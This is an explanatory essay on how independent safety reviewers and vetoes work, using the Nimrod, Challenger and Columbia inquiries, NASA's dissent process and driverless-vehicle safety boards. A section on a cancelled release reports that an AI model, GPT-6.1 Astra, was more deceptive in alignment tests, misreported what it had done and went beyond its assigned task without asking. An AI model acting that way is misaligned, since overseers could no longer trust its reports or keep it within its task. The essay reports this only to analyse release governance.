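Nimrod XV230 caught fire on 2 September 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling, and exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, spent two years investigating the causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The review had no statutory powers, was based in the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and borrowed some of the ministry's staff. It might fail a formal test of independence, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, has no doubt that it was independent, because of its conclusions and because Haddon-Cave was willing to name the people he considered incompetent.

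Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and entered a compartment containing a duct that carried very hot air. The manufacturers had created this danger in three stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The aircraft may have crashed without any part failing. Testing each part separately would not have revealed such a danger, but a safety case should have, because preparing one involves examining how the parts could together cause harm.

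Work on the Nimrod safety case began in 2001, and military regulations required one from September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed and modified the Nimrod, did the first two phases. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had shown them to be under control, and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard at the hot-air duct, numbered H73, was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

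Other parts of the safety case were wrong. The MOD set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, after the review, and the regulator's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* compares several of the safety case's statements with the real aircraft.

| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the compartment would detect and put out a fire | The compartment had no such equipment |
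| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout the flight to supply an extra air-conditioning unit |
| Insulation kept the ducts cooler on the outside than the air inside them | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had a leak about once a fortnight |

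Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. A leak every fortnight is 26 leaks a year. At one leak per million hours of flight, the Nimrods would have had to fly 26 million hours a year, which would take almost 3,000 aircraft flying continuously. Even if BAE meant the figure to apply to each coupling separately, a comparison with the maintenance records should have raised doubts.

The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod could have corrected much of the table from memory. But Haddon-Cave (2017), in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, helped draw up the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. He also says that the MOD outsourced the safety case entirely, but the review is more exact and describes a third phase that the MOD did itself.

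According to the review, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open. A list of these hazards would have fitted on a few slides. Both the MOD and the independent adviser had copies of the reports and could have discovered the problem by reading them.

The MOD's Nimrod project team did not read BAE's reports carefully. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case without enough supervision, and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit it, although its own safety plan called for one. After signing off BAE's work, the team carried out the third phase, deciding what to do about the remaining hazards, and rated the fire hazard at the duct "Tolerable". This was the last good chance to catch the danger, and the MOD was responsible for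 the decision, whatever BAE had concealed.

QinetiQ, a technology company that had grown out of the MOD's research agency, acted as independent adviser but never clarified what that role involved. It sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the critical handover meeting, and its representatives asked no searching questions there. QinetiQ then supported the sign-off without reading any of BAE's reports. The review calls its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

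When the review came out, QinetiQ promised to learn from it, while BAE said that nobody would ever determine the cause of the accident, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE has a point about the physical cause, because most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it. But the safety case was wrong about the fire equipment, and would have been just as wrong if XV230 had landed safely.

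### Money and attention at the Ministry of Defence

In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave links the project team's carelessness to years of cuts and reorganisation, which he blames on a 1998 defence review. The part of the MOD that maintained equipment had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq required more flying, and delays to the Nimrod's replacement kept the old aircraft in service. The team's leader, George Baber, told the Nimrod review that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a layer of senior supervision.

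In 1998 a team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned that the Nimrod force had too few people, was losing experience and was trying to do as much as before with fewer working aircraft. Officials dismissed this as uninformed crew-room comment. In the following years the inspectorate disappeared, along with other safety bodies and the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF.

The chapter makes a strong case that the project team was under pressure, but it is harder to establish that the pressure caused the bad safety case. Haddon-Cave says that the pressure partly explains the failures of Baber and a colleague, but does not excuse them. A busy team may well put off a long technical report, but the MOD's savings targets don't directly explain why BAE and QinetiQ also did poor work. A critic's self-published page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, claims that the MOD's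 failures went back to the mid-1980s and that Haddon-Cave ignored evidence of this. The page is a weak source, but if the claim is right, the cuts after 1998 explain less than the review suggests.

### What failed in each case

The table below separates independence, authority, resources and competence, as far as the inquiries allow. Nimrod has two rows because the project team and its adviser failed in different ways.

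| | Independence | Authority | Resources | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Failed: safety staff reported to managers whose work they checked | Failed: they had no part in the launch decision | Failed: staff numbers fell as flights increased | Failed: nobody analysed the O-ring trend |
| Columbia | Failed: the shuttle programme paid for its own checking | Failed: the central office could not direct safety work | Failed: safety offices could not do their own detailed analyses | Failed in part: staff accepted risks without using the tools they had |
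| Nimrod, MOD team | Failed in part: the same team had to save money and keep the aircraft flying | Sufficient: it could have rejected BAE's work | Strained by cuts and reorganisation | Failed: it didn't act as an informed customer |
| Nimrod, QinetiQ | Sufficient on paper: a separate company that had not designed the aircraft | Untested: it never refused its support | Unclear: nothing suggests that it lacked time to read the reports | Failed in practice, though perhaps not for lack of skill |

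At NASA everything failed together, so neither shuttle accident shows which factor mattered most. If Marshall's safety staff had reported to headquarters in 1985 but still had not assembled the O-ring data, they would have had the standing to object but no grounds to do so. If they had assembled the data but still reported to the director of Science and Engineering, they would have had to persuade the person responsible for the hardware.

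QinetiQ's failure is more informative because its formal independence was good. As a separate company, it would have met even the "independent organisation" level that IEC 61508 reserves for the most dangerous systems. It may still have been reluctant to refuse approval, because the MOD was paying it and wanted the safety case finished. But the review mostly describes neglect, and an assessor who doesn't open the reports will miss the same hazards whatever the motive.

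None of the four factors fully explains this. QinetiQ presumably employed engineers who could have understood the reports, so a lack of skill alone doesn't explain the result. Diligence is a separate requirement, and a standard can't easily ensure it with rules about departments and reporting lines. A company can at least ask for evidence of it, such as a list of the three weakest parts of the safety case with page numbers, which an assessor couldn't produce from a slide presentation.

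Organisations also lack people with the skills to challenge a safety case. The Military Aviation Authority summarises an article in which Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, argues that organisations recognise the skill of writing a safety case but overlook the skill of challenging one. Haddon-Cave adds that audits of military safety cases tended to look at the process instead of the substance. A former inspector had already made the same complaint about railways to the British public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

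### Vaughan's explanation

The inquiries mostly describe safety organisations that were too weak to stop a bad decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed the rules, and that the rules had gradually come to permit something dangerous, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Her conclusion contradicts the widespread belief that the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

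The design of the shuttle's O-rings did not allow for any erosion. When erosion appeared, engineers investigated, ran tests and concluded that a ring could lose some material and still seal. The shuttle then flew safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and some erosion became normal. Engineers then only had to compare each new case with the last one. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, against a forecast maximum of 0.070. Marshall placed a formal constraint on the next six launches without telling the programme office, and the shuttle kept flying.

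The Rogers Commission had similarly found that Thiokol and NASA managers "came to accept" the seal problems as an unavoidable risk (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The commission believed that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. But if Vaughan is right, a larger safety staff might have read the same test reports, applied the same limits and agreed that the erosion was acceptable.

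The Columbia and Nimrod accidents both support Vaughan on this point. In Columbia's case, safety staff attended the meetings and accepted the engineers' analysis. In the Nimrod's case, people at all three organisations assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of service, so the safety case seemed to record something they already knew. Like the O-ring problems, the Nimrod's fuel leaks had become familiar long before the accident.

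The Challenger evidence is more mixed. Thiokol's engineers had lived with O-ring damage for years, but they still recognised the danger and objected to the launch when the forecast turned cold. They could not make the decision themselves. Nobody knows how NASA would have reacted to a proper analysis of the trend in O-ring damage, because nobody produced one. Normalisation can explain why people weren't looking for the trend, and the shortage of staff can explain why no one found it by chance. The record does not clearly favour either explanation.

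The later inquiries are less independent of Vaughan than they may seem. Vaughan worked with the Columbia board and helped to write its report. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by Human Factors 101, notes that the Nimrod review devotes most of a chapter to Columbia. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, lists twelve parallels between the two accidents, including "normalisation of deviance" and cuts in staff. Some of the resemblance is surely real, but an investigator who has studied Columbia is more likely to see its features in another accident. The three reports are therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than three independent findings would be.

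### What more independent staff would have changed

In a 1990 paper, Vaughan examined the bodies that were supposed to oversee the shuttle's safety and found a dilemma that resembles the choice between close and distant assessors. The Presidential Commission describes two panels that illustrate it. Congress established the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in law after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. It had at most nine members, and no more than four could come from NASA. The panel lasted, and its studies ranged from tyres to management, but it apparently never studied the booster joint in detail and didn't know enough about it. The Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel, which met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, consisted of NASA staff who knew the vehicle well, but its existence depended on the programme. NASA had planned it only for the development and test flights, and merged it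 into another group when its chairman retired in 1981.

Adding checkers can also make each one less careful, because each expects someone else to catch a problem. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this as "social shirking" in 2004, when writing about guards at nuclear sites. It seems to have happened with the Nimrod. The project team could rely on BAE's expertise and QinetiQ's advice, while QinetiQ could assume that BAE and the MOD had checked the details.

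Suppose each of three organisations has an 80% chance of spotting a given error if it checks properly. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the second and third simply trust the first, the probability is 20%, which is 25 times higher, although the file contains three signatures in both cases. The true figure for the Nimrod is unknown, but the example shows why the number of independent reviewers is weak evidence that an error would be caught unless one also knows what each of them read.

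The explanations lead to different reforms. If the main problem is that safety staff depend on the programme they assess, they need their own budget and a superior outside it. The Columbia board recommended a separate technical authority for this reason, and NASA later created one. Aviation journalist Warwick quotes the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, as saying the organisational cause of the accident was the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances".

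If the main problem is normalisation, reviewers also need to compare each new fault with the original requirement, and be suspicious of a limit that has moved several times. A driverless taxi company might first claim that its cars never move off while a school bus has its stop arm out, then accept one violation a month because nobody was hurt, and later three. A new reviewer who sees only the monthly change will find a small increase, and may not realise that the claim in the first safety case has been false for some time. Reviewers need to be independent of the company's habits as well as its managers, and people who stay in the job for years may lose that independence even if their pay and position don't change.

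Neither reform would remove the pressures that came from above the safety staff. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the board traced Columbia's loss partly to years of tight budgets and the compromises made to win approval for the shuttle. A safety office can't set the budget, even if it reports that there is too little money for the planned flights.

Haddon-Cave's main proposal, repeated in the 2017 speech, was that the MOD should stop outsourcing its safety cases, rename them "risk cases" and give front-line crews and mechanics a major role in writing them. The review also demanded thorough independence in regulation and auditing, as Haddon-Cave restated in the 2013 speech. The two ideas are mostly compatible, because people who know the aircraft would write the argument and others would challenge it. However, the regulator was to own the risk cases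 and help draw them up, which could leave it judging its own work. The Military Aviation Authority now makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks, which leaves the regulator freer to object.

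## What happens when a safety team says no?

A negative safety assessment can stop a release, delay it or change nothing, depending on the organisation's rules. Koopman suggests asking whether the assessment is a veto, a list of problems that engineers must fix before launch, or a guideline that senior managers can ignore. He also asks whether the assessor gives the opinion in writing or only verbally, which avoids a paper trail in case things go wrong.

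### From advice to a power to halt

Suppose a safety team reviews new software for driverless taxis and finds that nobody has tested it with a school bus on the far side of a five-lane road. The finding could have any of five effects.

| Effect | Who can overrule it | What people should write down | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Anyone with a say over the release | Often nothing | Ask for it late, or not at all |
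| Recorded objection | The release authority | The objection, the answer and the name of whoever gave it | Persuade the objector to keep it informal |
| Condition to meet before release | Whoever can waive the condition | What evidence would meet it, and who judges that | Accept weak evidence, or keep granting waivers |
| Veto | Only a body named in advance, such as the board of directors | The reasons, and any decision to overrule them | Class the release as too minor to need review, or replace the person with the veto |
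| Halt to current operations | Whoever may order a restart | What prompted the halt, and what would justify restarting | Keep bad news from the person who can order a halt |

A safety team's conditions stop working when managers keep waiving them. In 1985 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center made the O-ring problem a formal constraint on shuttle launches, then waived it flight after flight. Each waiver may look reasonable by itself, so someone needs to track how many are granted.

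A veto is also weaker than a rule that nothing goes ahead without the safety team's signature, because a missing signature blocks the release without anyone having to act. Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch, so they could not have used a veto. If the launch had required a safety engineer's signature, someone would have had to contact one. A signature doesn't guarantee that the signer has read the report, though. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed for reports without reading them.

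Once cars are on the road, they keep running unless somebody acts. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, decided not to ground its fleet immediately after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. A rule can make stopping the default instead. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted one for training and testing its more capable models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When monitoring software reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof was the reverse during Columbia's last flight, when NASA's engineers had to show that there was a danger before managers would act. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed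 to run the models it covers.

### How an objection travels through NASA

The Columbia board recommended that an independent authority, funded directly by headquarters, set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on all waivers to them. The authority was to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) explain that NASA first proposed a corps of "warrant holders", modelled on the US Navy's submarine safety programme. It later adopted a structure closer to Goddard's existing one, in which engineering and safety each have a chain of command outside the projects. It also extended the scheme from the shuttle to all its programmes. NASA (2013) also traces its protection of dissenting opinions to the Columbia report.

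NASA's Administrator, the head of the agency, formally delegates a power called technical authority to particular people in engineering, safety and medicine. NASA's governance handbook (NASA 2020, last amended in December 2023) requires their funding to be independent of the programmes. They have something close to a veto over departures from their own technical requirements. A project that wants to depart from one of these requirements has to ask for a waiver. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, their decision binds the project, although the project can ask for a review at a higher level.

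For the many disputes that don't involve a waiver, NASA has a procedure called formal dissent, a recorded objection with a right of appeal. An engineer at Goddard could use it, for example, if they believed that a project had accepted a thruster valve after too few tests in the cold.

1. The engineer tells the project's specialist lead, its lead systems engineer or the head of the engineer's own branch. The lead systems engineer, who holds technical authority at project level, warns the project manager that a formal dissent may follow and tries to settle the matter.
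2. If that fails, the engineer asks for a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their separate positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present the dispute together to the next level of management. When people in separate chains disagree, the issue rises one level in each, as NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain.
4. An engineer who is still dissatisfied can keep appealing, through Goddard's head of engineering, the centre's director and NASA's Chief Engineer, up to the Administrator.
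5. Managers who reject the dissent have to explain why to the engineer and to the people above the engineer.

Goddard's director can also ask for a quick hearing at any level, which would matter if the launch were the next morning.

NASA does not want every disagreement to go this far. Its *Dissenting Opinion Process* contrasts a formal dissent with remarks such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." Hyde and colleagues also warn against "churn", most often an argument that drags on after a programme has accepted a risk, because nobody has filed a dissent to force a decision. The warning encourages people to file, but it could also make an engineer who keeps raising a problem look like a nuisance.

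Independence is weakest at the bottom of the chain. A project's lead systems engineer both works on the design and holds technical authority over it. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* allows this on certain conditions and says it is consistent with the principle that people cannot grade their own work. That is hard to accept when the dispute is about the lead systems engineer's own design choice. The engineer with the valve problem can go to the branch head instead, but has to be willing to bypass a senior colleague.

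Formal dissent might not have helped the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's damaged wing. NASA requires a dissent to have a clear and sound rationale, and Hyde and colleagues call the process "data-driven", but these engineers had little data. They could have argued that nobody could rule out fatal damage without the pictures, which seems a sound rationale, but they would still have needed a manager who agreed. Under the present system, however, they could at least have taken the request to managers outside the shuttle programme, and whoever refused it would have had to explain why.

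NASA reviewed the arrangements in 2018, fifteen years after the Columbia accident. The original recommendation was to narrow the scope of technical authority, but NASA left the scope unchanged after receiving comments, according to its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). It also kept the independent funding model and decided to improve the dissent process. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) then called for staff to identify the minimum core of technical authority that needed independent funding, and to look for gaps and possible excess. The review is evidence that NASA thought the system worth keeping, but not that the system prevents accidents.

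It is harder to establish how often a formal dissent changes a decision. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* mentions numerous examples that led to improvements. The three speakers at the Goddard seminar each presented an example, including one about the X-ray telescope XRISM, so senior engineers do use or handle the procedure, but their slides don't give the outcomes. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's review of dissent channels across US government agencies, found few public success stories. It notes that some channels only inform leaders of a disagreement, while others, mostly in technical agencies, must reach a conclusion. NASA's channel is of the second kind, which should make it more effective. Successes may also go unnoticed, because a prevented accident doesn't lead to an investigation.

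### Company boards and advisory councils

Waymo has published a fairly full account of how it approves software, but has disclosed less about what happens when the people involved disagree. Its Safety Board approves the targets for each release before the evaluation begins, which makes them harder to lower once the results are in. The board also decides whether the release goes ahead, so the same people set the standard and judge whether the software meets it.

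Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) describes the board as a group that works together to resolve safety issues and approve new safety activities. People from the engineering, product, operations, safety and legal divisions take part in approvals. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) outlines this structure but doesn't name the board's members, explain how they vote or mention a veto for the safety division. If each division had one vote and the majority decided, the other four could outvote safety. If a release needed unanimous approval, any of the five could block it.

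*Safe to Deploy* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, but doesn't say who he reports to. The reporting line matters even if a chief safety officer has a formal veto. One who reports to the head of product would have to refuse a launch their boss wants, then discuss next year's budget with the same person. Reporting to the chief executive leaves a milder conflict, which a company could reduce by requiring board approval to dismiss the chief safety officer.

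The Safety Board's power to limit a rollout is useful when the evidence is good for Phoenix but thin for a city with snow. It is also a tempting compromise when board members disagree. A smaller rollout exposes fewer people to a fault, but it doesn't reduce the danger to each of them.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, publishes the structure of its safety case online. Outsiders can usefully learn from this diagram of claims what Aurora thinks it has to prove, but not who would stop the trucks if a claim turned out to be false.

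An advisory council has a different job from a release board. Lampinen's *Where next for autonomous safety assessment?* describes the Safety Advisory Council at Gatik, a driverless-trucking company. Mark Rosekind, a former head of NHTSA and one of the outside experts on the council, says its role is to provide "guidance and evaluation". Neither gives it the power to stop a truck. Koopman recommends that when a company cites an advisory board as proof of safety, journalists ask whether the board can block a release until it is satisfied that the company has dealt with all its concerns. He thinks such boards may be valuable but are probably no substitute for an independent safety assessment.

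Outside advisers have careers elsewhere and can resign in public, which gives them a source of influence that employees usually lack. A public resignation would embarrass a company that appointed well-known experts to win trust. The threat is weaker if the advisers have signed confidentiality agreements, and it is of little use against a single bad release, since an adviser can resign only once.

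### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In alignment tests, which measure how well a model behaves as people want it to, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking for further instructions, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

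OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of these results, so its safety tests clearly had some influence. But the decision is weak evidence about whether its safety staff could have stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended the decision and put it in the "normal course" category. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by refusing, because it had released the previous version less than a month earlier and hoped to build later models from the same base.

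OpenAI's published rules give its safety advisers no veto. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board of directors can reverse a decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. In the table above, this counts as a recorded objection, with a possible appeal to the board. The framework deals with severe harm, so it may not have governed a decision about a model that misreported its work to users.

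OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is firmer about the outcome. It commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and to document why it considers the risk of any released model acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. However, OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If the people developing a model can also decide that the group needn't look at it, the requirement to pass review is much weaker than it sounds.

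Outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's standard for release was. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them. Public accounts also omit the pass mark, who first proposed cancelling the release and whether anyone objected. Most importantly, they don't show how many earlier models nearly failed but were released anyway. The public would see a single cancellation whether a company had released nine doubtful models before holding back a tenth or had held back the only doubtful model it had, even though those safety processes are very different.

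OpenAI has since agreed to let outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

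### Could a veto make developers careless?

Developers have less reason to look for their own mistakes if another team will catch them. They may also expect the other team to take the blame. Koopman observes that a required independent assessment can give senior managers "protective cover". He counts this as an advantage, but managers could use the same cover after an accident by pointing out that the assessors had approved the release.

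The usual reply is that developers remain responsible for safety and another group confirms their work. Under NASA's handbook, a project manager remains ultimately responsible for the project's safe conduct, and having a technical authority does not reduce that responsibility. This is the right principle, but stating it in a handbook won't keep people careful if they are confident that someone else will find their errors.

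A veto can be worthwhile even if it makes developers less careful. Suppose developers working alone miss 10% of dangerous faults, and a safety team with a veto misses 20% of the faults that reach it. If the developers stay as careful as before, 10% × 20% = 2% of the faults get past both groups. If they relax and miss 30%, then 6% get through, which is still better than the 10% that would get through without the safety team. With these numbers, the veto does more harm than good only if the developers miss more than half of the faults.

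The result is very different with a poor safety team. If it misses 80% of the faults that reach it, the developers' own miss rate only has to rise from 10% to 12.5% to cancel the benefit, because 12.5% × 80% = 10%. The benefit is also easy to cancel if the safety team is skilled but tends to overlook the same faults as the developers. The objection is therefore most convincing when a company gives a strong veto to a team that lacks the people or skill to use it well, because the developers relax and trust a check that catches few faults.

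To check whether developers are relying on the safety team to find faults for them, a company can record the faults the team finds and ask whether the developers should have caught them first. If the team keeps finding missing tests that any developer could have noticed, the developers have probably begun to rely on it. The company can then send the release back without a detailed list of corrections, so that the developers have to find the remaining gaps themselves.

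## How can one judge whether a safety team has enough people and skill?

Before a company gives its safety team a veto, it needs to know whether the team has enough people with the right skills. The simplest measure is the ratio of safety staff to development staff, but no major standard for driverless cars sets one. ISO 26262, UL 4600 and the usual guidance on safety management systems all leave the ratio to the company.

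### What the standards ask for instead

ISO 26262 requires only that people have "a sufficient level of skills, competence and qualification" for their responsibilities, according to an unofficial copy of the clause in ProcessOn's *Competence management*. The standard suggests training in subjects such as usual safety practices, ISO 26262 itself and the company's own rules, which an engineer could complete without learning how neural networks fail.

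The standard is just as open-ended about resources. Managers must provide the necessary resources, according to *Management of Functional Safety (ISO 26262)*, a page by the consultancy Kugler Maag. The project manager must verify that there are enough, according to LHP, an engineering firm. But the project manager also has a deadline, and asking for two more assessors may mean admitting that the project will be late.

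UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose the basis for their competence, which at least lets others disagree. For railway safety management systems, the European Union Agency for Railways' *Competence* defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". Someone who has passed every course but never notices a fault in a bad safety case isn't competent by this definition.

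The vague wording makes sense because ISO 26262 applies to a supplier of electric window controls as well as to a company that builds a whole driverless taxi, and any single staffing ratio would be wrong for most of them. But it leaves auditors with little to measure against. They can check that a manager declared the resources sufficient, but they can't easily show that the manager was wrong.

### What developers disclose

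Hardly any developer of driverless vehicles publishes the size of its safety team. Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, describes its safety organisation in some detail in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). A Safety Review Board of senior leaders approves safety cases and decides on releases. A safety assurance programme, which the company calls independent, monitors safety figures, audits the safety management system and updates the risk register. The description doesn't include the number of people who do any of this work.

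Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published its method for calculating risk in August 2026. The text, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), explains how the company estimates miles between collisions, injuries and deaths, but gives no staffing figures. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) compares the publication to showing your work on a maths problem, and adds that it is not an independent certification. Outsiders can now criticise Zoox's method, but they still can't tell how many people check that Zoox has followed it.

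News of layoffs is hard to interpret too. In February 2025 Cruise cut about half of its nearly 2,300 employees after General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service. NBC New York's *GM cuts 50% of Cruise staff after ending robotaxi business* reports that the chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, was leaving the same week, and that about 88% of the remaining employees worked in engineering or related roles. That is roughly 1,000 people in those roles and 140 elsewhere. Safety analysts could be in either group, so the safety team may have lost more than half its members or far fewer. Cruise also had less safety work to do, because it no longer planned to run robotaxis.

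In June 2026, Rivian, an electric carmaker that is also developing autonomous vehicles, laid off hundreds of people in service and customer roles, including sales and marketing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rivian lays off hundreds of workers days after new vehicle deliveries begin* (2026). Neither case shows a company singling out its safety team for layoffs. There is very little public evidence of such layoffs in 2025 and 2026, perhaps because they were rare or because companies seldom give enough detail to reveal them.

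Developers answer some questions about staff when a politician asks. Senator Markey's office has published their letters about remote assistance. Aurora's letter, for example, states that all its remote specialists are employees based in the United States. These specialists advise trucks on the road and don't assess safety cases, but a senator could just as easily ask developers how many people assess their safety cases.

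### Why a staffing ratio misleads

Even if every company published a ratio, the figures would be hard to compare, because companies count different people as safety staff. Zoox's job advertisement *Sensing and Perception System Safety Engineer* (2026) describes a team that builds the safety case and also designs the vehicle to keep working after a fault. An engineer on that team might design a backup system and then argue that it is good enough. Both jobs improve safety, but only some of the team's hours go into the safety case, and engineers reviewing their own designs would not be independent.

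The ratio of safety staff to developers can mislead because not everyone with "safety" in their job title reviews safety claims. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have 300 developers. The first has 30 safety staff, of whom 24 design safety features and 6 review claims. The second has 10, all of whom review claims. The first company's ratio is one to ten and the second's is one to thirty, yet the second has more reviewers.

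Other companies spread safety work among people who don't have "safety" in their titles. Torc, a driverless-truck company, writes that its engineers and operations staff contribute to every part of the safety case, while the chief safety officer is accountable for the whole. That officer, Kenner, formerly of Cruise, argues that if producing safety evidence feels like extra work, the development process needs improving. Spreading the work this way has much to recommend it, because the engineers who build a feature know best how it might fail. But Torc would look badly staffed under a staffing ratio that counted only the chief safety officer's department, and lavishly staffed under one that counted everyone who contributes.

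Ratios are more useful for identifying extreme cases and changes over time. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, which is clearly inadequate even without a benchmark. A falling number of safety staff is also a warning if the work is growing, as happened at NASA before the Challenger accident. In less clear cases, one has to compare the number of people with the amount of work.

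### Counting the hours

The assessors' workload depends heavily on how often the software changes. Zoox, for example, updates its safety case before any safety-relevant change to its software, hardware or operations. Motional tests new software every day but puts only its best candidate through full validation before driverless use. The number of versions that reach the road is therefore a better guide to the workload than the number engineers write.

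Suppose a company releases new software every fortnight. Each release changes 60 claims in the safety case, and each changed claim takes 5 hours to review, for a total of 300 hours. After meetings, training and holidays, an assessor has 50 hours a fortnight for reviewing. The company therefore needs 300 ÷ 50 = 6 assessors.

If a safety team has only four reviewers, they have 200 hours to review 60 claims. They can spend 3 hours 20 minutes on each claim, or they can review 40 properly, at five hours each, and leave 20 unreviewed. The company then doubles its release rate.

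| Releases per fortnight | Changed claims per release | Hours needed | Assessors needed | What four assessors can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 300 | 6 | 3 h 20 min per claim, or leave 20 unreviewed |
| 2 | 60 | 600 | 12 | 1 h 40 min per claim, or leave 80 unreviewed |
| 2 | 30 | 300 | 6 | 3 h 20 min per claim, or leave 20 unreviewed |

The last row matters because faster releases don't always mean more work. If developers only divide the same changes into smaller batches, the total work stays about the same, apart from the time assessors need to learn each new version. Small batches may even be easier to review. But if the same claims change in every release, assessors have to review them each time.

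With 300 developers, the company needs one assessor for every 50 developers at the old release rate. If it releases twice as often, with 60 changed claims each time, it needs one for every 25, even though the number of developers hasn't changed.

A company with four assessors could also make up the shortfall without hiring, by releasing every three weeks instead of every two. Each assessor would then have 75 hours per release, giving the team the full 300. Few managers would welcome the slower schedule, but adopting it is quicker than finding two experts, and it makes the effect of a small safety team visible.

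Six assessors would also be a bare minimum. If one is ill for a fortnight, the other five have 250 hours between them and leave 10 claims unreviewed. When the sixth returns, the team is fully occupied with the next release and can't catch up. A seventh assessor would give the team 50 spare hours each fortnight, enough to clear those 10 claims.

The calculation depends on two numbers that a company can easily get wrong. The five-hour figure is an average. A claim about the wording of a training manual might take an hour to review, while a claim about a new method of predicting traffic might take a week. The company should time some thorough reviews before it settles on a figure, because managers who start from the staff they already have can always find an average that makes that staff seem sufficient.

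The other doubtful number is 60, because it depends on someone correctly deciding which claims a release affects. Developers can usually do this most easily, but even they may not know. For example, a list of the claims affected by Waymo's new prediction method might well have omitted the one about stopped school buses. Assessors therefore need time, beyond the hours planned for listed claims, to look for effects that nobody has listed.

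### Enough people with the wrong skills

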